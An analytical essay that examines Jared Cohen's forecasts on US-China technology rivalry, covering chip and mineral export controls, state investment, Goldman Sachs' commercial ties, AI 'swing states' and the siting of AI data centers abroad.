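One of Cohen's earlier forecasts fits these events better. In *Uncharted territory*, a 2023 Goldman Sachs podcast with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, he called relations with China "a tale of two branches of government". He thought presidents would try to calm things down while the parties in Congress competed to be harsher. He was talking about Biden, but the forecast also describes Trump's second term reasonably well.

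### China's own controls

By the spring of 2026 Beijing was also deciding which American chips China could buy, whereas in Cohen's account of the chip controls Washington decides. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200 sales had been finalized and that Chinese policy was an impediment, according to The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*. Trump's trade representative said the two sides did not discuss chip controls when Trump visited Beijing in May. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) explains that China had been restricting imports of American chips because it wanted to become self-reliant, even where its own products were still worse. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that Huawei's best chips reach only 60 to 70 percent of an H200's performance.

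Cohen and Lee reported in 2023 that China had answered the chip rules with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite, minerals in which it had a long-standing advantage. Cohen told Bremmer that he worried about something worse, a "supply chain war" in which China would cut off a vital product and disguise the cutoff as quality control or a recall. He thought this was a more immediate danger than a conflict over Taiwan.

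China restricted mineral exports openly, and BISI credits those restrictions with pressuring the United States to soften its position on chips. In February 2026 Cohen noted that Washington had relaxed its controls on semiconductors and Beijing its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. He didn't discuss whether the two governments had traded these concessions. If they had, Washington was now using the small yard for bargaining as well as for national security.

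In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Even so, the proposal fits poorly with Cohen's picture of a China whose models spread because they are open, since future open-source releases would still need licences, though through a simpler process.

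### Where de-risking stops

Cohen told Bremmer that the United States and China were stuck with each other. China had a high concentration of supply chains, "many of which can't be diversified", and the United States had the dollar. Washington wanted to reduce its dependence in minerals, medicines, microelectronics and other goods, but Cohen said it was not clear to him where the integrated economy ended and the "decoupled or derisked" one began. He thought the worst miscalculations could happen amid this uncertainty. The China Strategy Group's test for sensitive technologies doesn't resolve it, because the test identifies what a country would like to protect but not whether anyone else can supply the goods.

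He gave CNN the same warning in 2023, when he said the bank wanted to prevent one country's geopolitical aspirations from outpacing "the economic realities of what's possible". His example was his institute's paper on critical minerals, which he said explained why parts of that supply chain were "particularly difficult" to diversify. A country can open mines and refineries elsewhere with enough time and money, but Cohen was warning against acting as though it already had.

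In TIME, he used the making of an AI chip to illustrate the limits of self-reliance. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it relies on German and Japanese parts. American and Japanese companies dominate etching, a later step that carves the pattern into the chip. A country that wanted to do all this alone would have to reproduce several of the world's hardest manufacturing processes. Cohen and Lee put the price of a single lithography machine at $330 million or more, and Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at 90 percent.

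The example supports Cohen's statement that no country can be entirely self-reliant, but it doesn't show that the United States and China can't separate. Every company and country he names in the supply chain is American or friendly to the United States, which is why the export controls work at all. The American weakness in this chain is the risk of losing Taiwan. Minerals are a better example of dependence on China, but Cohen mentions China's dominance there only briefly.

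### Companies and state money

In 2013 Schmidt and Cohen thought technology platforms were becoming powers in their own right. At Goldman, Cohen has continued to see companies as having the main role in AI. He and Lee wrote in 2023 that leadership "does not come primarily from state-led initiatives". They said governments need a strategy but also world-class companies and research institutions, which depend on property rights and predictable rules. They thought China had hurt itself with the crackdown on technology companies that it began in about 2020.

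The private companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have since produced China's best-known models, so companies have led there too. But they did so after the crackdown, which evidently left more dynamism than Cohen and Lee feared. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal argues that the leading labs are "indispensable partners for states" because the ability to build new models, and the understanding of their weaknesses, lie mostly inside those labs.

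Cohen's second claim is that geopolitics now affects "every single business in every sector and geography". He told Bremmer that companies outside energy and technology had previously been largely immune. This is an exaggeration, since banks had already had to deal with sanctions on Iran, but the trend is real. Cohen's own employer, Goldman, advises clients on the technology split and has been affected by it. Semafor's *AI divisions deepen between US and China* (2026) reports that Goldman stopped its Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic's AI models in April 2026.

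The third claim came in a December 2025 Foreign Policy essay, *The New Wealth of Nations*, in which Cohen and Lee (2025) described the rise of "instrumental capital", state-directed money meant both to earn a return and to project national power. "How countries invest is, increasingly, how they compete," they wrote. They argued that governments had become some of the world's most important owners and investors as well as regulators. Johnson (2025), in *Doha Forum session spotlights shift to strategic state investment*, reported that Cohen's examples at the forum that month were American industrial subsidies, China's state-backed companies and the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings.

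FEE's *Sovereign Wealth Funds and the West* (2025) repeats the essay's figures of $14 trillion held by 170 sovereign funds, including $5.6 trillion held by Middle Eastern funds. Cohen and Lee wrote that the Middle Eastern funds would be the world's third-largest economy if they were a country. This is misleading because it compares the funds' accumulated savings with what a country produces in one year.

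The idea that companies lead in AI seems to conflict with the idea that states compete by investing. In 2023 Cohen and Lee treated state direction as a handicap for China, but two years later they described state investment as a normal tool of great powers, including the United States. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) lists American government investments in the chipmaker Intel, the rare earth producer MP Materials and two other mining companies.

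The claims fit together if the state acts mainly as an investor in companies and leaves the research to them. The American examples are all in chips and minerals, where projects are slow and expensive and private investors may hesitate, and none is an AI lab. State money also still seems secondary in American AI. DealStreetAsia's *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds* reports that sovereign funds put $220.4 billion into the United States in the 18 months to December 2025, across all industries. The study's author considered that only "the tip of the iceberg", because many deals are secret, but it is far less than the $794 billion that analysts expected the big American cloud companies to spend in 2026 alone. "Not primarily state-led" is still a fair description, although it becomes harder to defend as AI gets more expensive and governments buy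 into the suppliers it needs.

### Goldman's interest

Cohen's employer makes money from the subjects he writes about. Goldman Sachs' *Global Institute* page offers clients "strategic advice and partnerships" as well as "analysis and commercial opportunities". In *Geopolitical competition is sending more shockwaves through the global economy* (2024), the bank's chief executive, David Solomon, told Cohen in an interview that understanding these events in a way that helps clients is "our job and our business".

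The bank also wants to finance AI. Goldman Sachs' *Harnessing AI for the Real Economy*, a page from its investment bankers, tells companies that those with a "decisive capital strategy" will define the next era of growth. In Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026), the bank estimates that the world will invest $7.6 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031 and expects a new wave of deals. TIME disclosed that Cohen works for Goldman, but not that Goldman has a stake in the AI build-out he described.

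Some of the platforms that carry his ideas also have a commercial tie to the bank. Foreign Policy interviewed him on its podcast in April 2025, and the show notes said the episode belonged to a series "brought to you by" the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, which he co-heads. The magazine published "The New Wealth of Nations" eight months later. The sponsorship, which the magazine disclosed, makes the podcast appearance poor evidence of independent interest in his views, but it doesn't mean that Goldman bought the essay or chose the interviewer's questions.

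These ties are a good reason to be wary of his broadest statements, especially his claim that geopolitics affects every business, since that makes every business a possible client. They matter less for claims that outsiders can check, such as the export figures or ASML's monopoly. Some of what he says is also awkward for the bank. He advised companies to build geopolitical expertise in house and told TIME's readers that many of today's top AI companies will fail.

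The bank's interests may have influenced what he leaves out more than what he says. He told CNN that a big part of the institute's work was asking "where does it make sense for Goldman Sachs to have an opinion?" A global bank could easily offend clients or governments by campaigning for tighter or looser chip controls. Cohen may also be unsure about the controls, as many people who study them are, but he recommended them more freely before he worked at the bank.

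## Why does he think other countries and data centers matter so much?

Cohen has given Washington more definite advice about where to put AI data centers than about who should be allowed to buy the chips inside them. He thinks the United States can't build everything it needs at home, so some of its AI will run in other countries, and it should choose those countries deliberately. This advice builds on an idea he published in 2023, that a group of countries outside the great powers can influence the competition between the United States and China.

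### Geopolitical swing states

Goldman published Cohen's essay "The Rise of Geopolitical Swing States" in May 2023. That summer he explained it to Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, in a podcast interview for CAFE. (Bharara mentioned that Goldman was a client of his law firm.) Cohen described swing states as relatively stable countries with their own global agendas and enough economic leverage to side with Washington on one issue and Beijing on another.

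He named four sources of leverage, and a country can have more than one. It may control part of a supply chain, as Indonesia does with 22 percent of the world's nickel. It may, like Vietnam, be a good place for companies to relocate factories from China. Norway, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have a lot of capital and are willing to use it for political ends. Cohen also counted France and Germany, because their leaders have national ambitions that don't always fit within the European Union.

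Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine, later Cohen's co-author on the techno-democracies proposal, used a similar term in 2012, when they called Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey "global swing states". All four were democracies at the time. Cohen dropped the requirement that swing states be democracies and chose them by their economic leverage, so his category includes the Gulf monarchies and one-party Vietnam.

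India was his best example. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the Biden administration presented the war as a battle between democracy and autocracy, but India, the world's largest democracy, stayed neutral. Cohen thought India could do this because Washington needed it as a counterweight to China anyway. He expected swing states to act mostly alone and cooperate when it benefited them, rather than form a bloc. The non-aligned countries of the Cold War, by contrast, had held meetings and tried to work together. He thought some swing states would overestimate their leverage and regret it later.

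The category is broad enough to include Vietnam as well as NATO members such as Norway and Germany. We can infer from a country's membership that it will bargain, but not which side it will take. Cohen told Bharara that the framework gives businesses "GPS coordinates" for finding more certainty in an uncertain world. That seems optimistic, since the countries in this group are defined by their willingness to change sides.

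### Eight countries with leverage over AI

In December 2023 Cohen and Lee applied the idea to AI. They looked for countries with at least one of four capabilities:

- economic or regulatory power over how companies develop and sell technology
- an unusual pool of AI talent and technology
- world-leading companies that control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain
- a clear national AI strategy, with the will and the money to carry it out

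They named eight key players: the United Kingdom, the UAE, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India. They discussed the European Union separately and called it "a leader on regulation, but not innovation".

Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan qualified mainly because they make chips or the machines that produce them. Britain and Israel had research talent and money, ranking third and fourth in the world for private AI investment. India was large and influenced how other developing countries think about technology. It had also shown that it would act against Chinese companies when it banned 59 prominent Chinese apps in June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash, even though China remained its top trading partner.

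The UAE had the most to bargain with relative to its size. It had appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, committed more than $10 billion, developed its own Arabic-language models and bought thousands of advanced chips, mostly from Western countries. Cohen and Lee wrote that Washington and Beijing were each trying to persuade Emirati companies to cut ties with the other.

The UAE and India fit the idea of a swing state well, but most of the other six don't. Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan could hardly side with China, which claims the island as its territory. An ally can still be slow to cooperate, as the eight-month delay before the Dutch export controls showed, but that is very different from switching sides. In practice, the countries on the list all have something both powers need.

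Having a major chip industry can also be dangerous. Taiwanese leaders have called theirs a "silicon shield" that protects the island from attack, but Cohen and Lee cite a Council on Foreign Relations report, which argued that Beijing might become more likely to attack because it would want control of TSMC.

### The case for data center diplomacy

Cohen made his best-known proposal, data center diplomacy, in a 2024 essay for Foreign Policy, "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics". This means using decisions about where to build AI data centers, and with which partners, as a tool of foreign policy. *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024), a post on the financial blog ZeroHedge, reprints much of the summary he sent to Goldman's clients. He also explained his reasoning in a November 2024 podcast with Goldman Sachs.

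He began with the shortage of space for the hardware that AI runs on. The United States had about 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers, but less than 3 percent of their capacity was vacant. Many of them were built for ordinary cloud computing. AI servers need much more power in the same floor area, so converting an old building is often too expensive or not feasible.

The bigger problem was electricity. Cohen said AI data centers need a steady supply, which he thought ruled out solar and wind. He said the United States would have to add roughly 35 gigawatts or more. That is about a third of the capacity of all its nuclear plants. Goldman's analysts estimated that data centers used 3 percent of American power in 2022 and could use 8 percent by 2030. The country had plenty of natural gas, but power demand had been flat for two decades, the grid was old, and permits for new infrastructure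 took a long time. People also objected to having power lines and data centers near their homes.

Cohen was right that money was not the obstacle. Goldman expected the largest technology companies to spend about $600 billion on AI data centers over three years, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for ‘data center diplomacy'*. By August 2026, analysts expected the big cloud companies' total capital spending to exceed that amount in a single year.

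From all this he concluded that the United States needed an "overflow option" abroad. He compared data with oil, but noted that governments can choose where to put data centers, which can go almost anywhere with enough power, land and network connections, whereas the location of oil depends on geology. He wanted Washington to list "able, willing, and trusted" partners, pool public and private money, and deal with security and privacy risks. Otherwise, companies would go wherever they could get power soonest, and Washington would have to accept the result.

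Later evidence supports his emphasis on delay. The Carnegie Endowment modeled the finances of data center projects, including construction, operating costs, taxes, revenue and timelines, and concluded in June 2026 that investors care most about "time to power", or how soon a site can get electricity.

Local opposition has grown too. The day before the November 2026 elections, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘A major risk to the global economy’* that 41 local data center measures were on the ballot in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Some would add requirements for developers, and others would ban construction. Voters had already decided six such measures that year, all against development. Even in Texas, the governor halted new approvals until the state completed an audit. But Alec Phillips of Goldman expected attention to "fade somewhat" after the election and thought a national moratorium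 unlikely.

Companies are still building in the United States, though. Lichtenberg also reported that spending on American data center construction reached a record annual rate of about $85 billion in August, up 73 percent in a year. In November 2024 Cohen had said the United States would have to make a very important decision about where to build within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in May 2026, with construction at home still growing fast. This doesn't refute him, since companies might have built even more with a better grid. But the American bottleneck looks more like an expensive delay than a hard limit, and the case for building abroad is weaker if companies can build at home by waiting a year or two.

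### China's spare power

In his 2026 TIME essay, Cohen wrote that while the United States faced power problems, new coal, nuclear and renewable plants could give China 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, roughly four times the capacity of all U.S. nuclear plants combined. That 400 gigawatts is more than eleven times the 35 gigawatts he had said the United States needed to add for AI.

The comparison probably overstates China's advantage. Some of those 400 gigawatts would come from renewable plants, and Cohen had said in 2024 that solar and wind don't work for AI. They can help if coal plants or batteries fill the gaps, but a gigawatt of solar capacity is still worth less than a gigawatt of nuclear because solar panels produce nothing at night.

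Chips matter more than electricity. Electricity can offset some of China's disadvantage, since a company can run more of the weaker chips if it accepts a higher power bill. But if McGuire's low estimate of Huawei's output is right, China will run out of chips long before it runs out of electricity. Its spare electricity would become much more valuable if Washington allowed large chip sales to China.

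Cohen also told the podcast audience that China was spending $6.1 billion on data center hubs "around the world" through a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. This seems to be a mistake, because "Western" refers to western China, where the government wants to process data from the crowded east. NBC Los Angeles correctly called it a national initiative. The program is evidence that Beijing takes data centers seriously, but not that it is competing for sites abroad.

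Cohen set America's "unparalleled network of global partners" against China's power supply. His newest example in TIME was Pax Silica, which he described as the State Department's flagship effort on AI and supply chain security. He gave it one sentence and didn't say whether it should help decide where data centers go. It resembles the supply chain work he and Fontaine had planned for their club of techno-democracies.

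### Who should host them?

Cohen discussed three groups of possible hosts in the podcast and said that none of them was a great option.

He did not doubt the loyalty of democracies such as Canada, Australia, France and the Nordic countries. In his client summary, he praised Canada's supply of land with power and network connections, and the cool Nordic climate, which helps keep servers from overheating. He also included Japan and South Korea. But he worried that democracies would have the same local fights as the United States, and that they had no record of building huge projects quickly. If Washington relied on them alone, it might end up with very little data center capacity.

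Indonesia and Malaysia have cheap, steady power. Cohen thought that if they became data center hubs, they would very probably let China use some of the capacity, which would defeat the purpose.

He thought Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had the best attributes for hosting data centers. They have cheap energy, empty land, money, governments that can build fast, and coastal sites that help with cooling. He guessed that the United States would use both democracies and the Gulf states, with a stronger pull toward the Gulf under Donald Trump. He also expected that if Saudi Arabia normalized relations with Israel, the deal would include an allocation of AI chips.

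Cohen himself raised the obvious objection that these countries are autocracies with close ties to China. China is their largest trading partner, and he asked how Washington could know they would still "stay on sides" in ten years. Advanced technology might leak to China in the meantime, and a government with a large share of America's AI capacity on its territory could later use it to extract concessions. Others share the concern. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also starts from the limits on American capacity, and outlines a research project on the security risks of building abroad and ways to reduce them.

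Asked why the Gulf states wouldn't work with China instead, Cohen said they couldn't build this infrastructure without American chips, which they could get only with Washington's approval. Swing states can usually work with both powers, but he said AI that needs the most advanced chips presents "a binary choice", at least in the short and medium term. All three were choosing the United States. He added that many Middle Eastern countries had been willing to remove Chinese-made hardware under some American pressure. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) later similarly described American deals in the Gulf as binding partners to one camp's technology while shutting out the other camp.

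This is a good answer for the years when a country is waiting for its chips, but it is less convincing for the ten-year problem, as Cohen's time limit suggests. He could have added that AI chips go out of date quickly, so a host country would keep needing new ones and Washington could keep threatening to withhold them. The threat would work until China could export comparable chips in large numbers, which Huawei's low output makes unlikely soon.

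Malaysia needs American chips as much as the UAE does, so if control over chips is enough to keep the UAE on Washington's side, it should work with Malaysia too. Cohen didn't explain why it wouldn't. His best reason for trusting the Gulf more than Southeast Asia was the removal of Chinese hardware, but that concerns past behavior, not control over chips.

Choosing between American and Chinese chips also does not determine which models a data center runs or who uses it. A Gulf company can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia hardware, and a Chinese company can rent time on the same hardware through the gap in the export rules that Congress was examining. Washington would therefore need conditions on who uses a foreign data center as well as on who owns the chips.

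Since the interview, data centers have also come under military threat. Defense.info describes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history, after which Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies as targets. In 2024, Cohen doubted the Gulf's future loyalty. But even a loyal host is risky if Iranian missiles can reach it, and that risk makes Canada's slow permits look more acceptable.

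### Goldman's newer list

In December 2026 the press reported on a new Goldman Sachs study of "AI swing states". The study plainly builds on Cohen's vocabulary, but PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026) and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026) attribute it to Goldman Sachs rather than to him.

According to CFi.CN, Goldman sorts the countries by what they supply. South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan are industrial gatekeepers, with companies that the chip industry can't do without. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Australia are capacity builders, which provide capital, energy and infrastructure. Britain, France, Canada and Israel are innovation hubs, and India, Brazil and Indonesia are demand creators because of their huge markets. The list includes seven of the eight countries that Cohen and Lee chose in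 2023. Taiwan is missing, but CFi.CN gives only examples for each group, so Goldman may still include it.

The demand creators are the biggest change. In the 2024 podcast, Cohen considered Indonesia only as a place to put data centers, and he thought it was a poor one. Goldman now treats Indonesia's future customers as a source of leverage, which makes sense if AI companies need many people to pay for what they are building.

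Goldman also appears more cautious about how long the leverage will last. It expects these countries to have only a short time to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence, and warns that economic leverage may not bring political independence. If money for AI becomes scarce, countries with large sovereign funds will be able to negotiate better terms. If demand is lower than expected, the same countries could end up subsidizing idle data centers. Cohen hardly discussed that risk in 2024, when he was concerned that the United States would have too few data centers.

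Countries with neither resources nor infrastructure to offer could become "AI deserts". High-income countries have 77 percent of the world's data center capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent.
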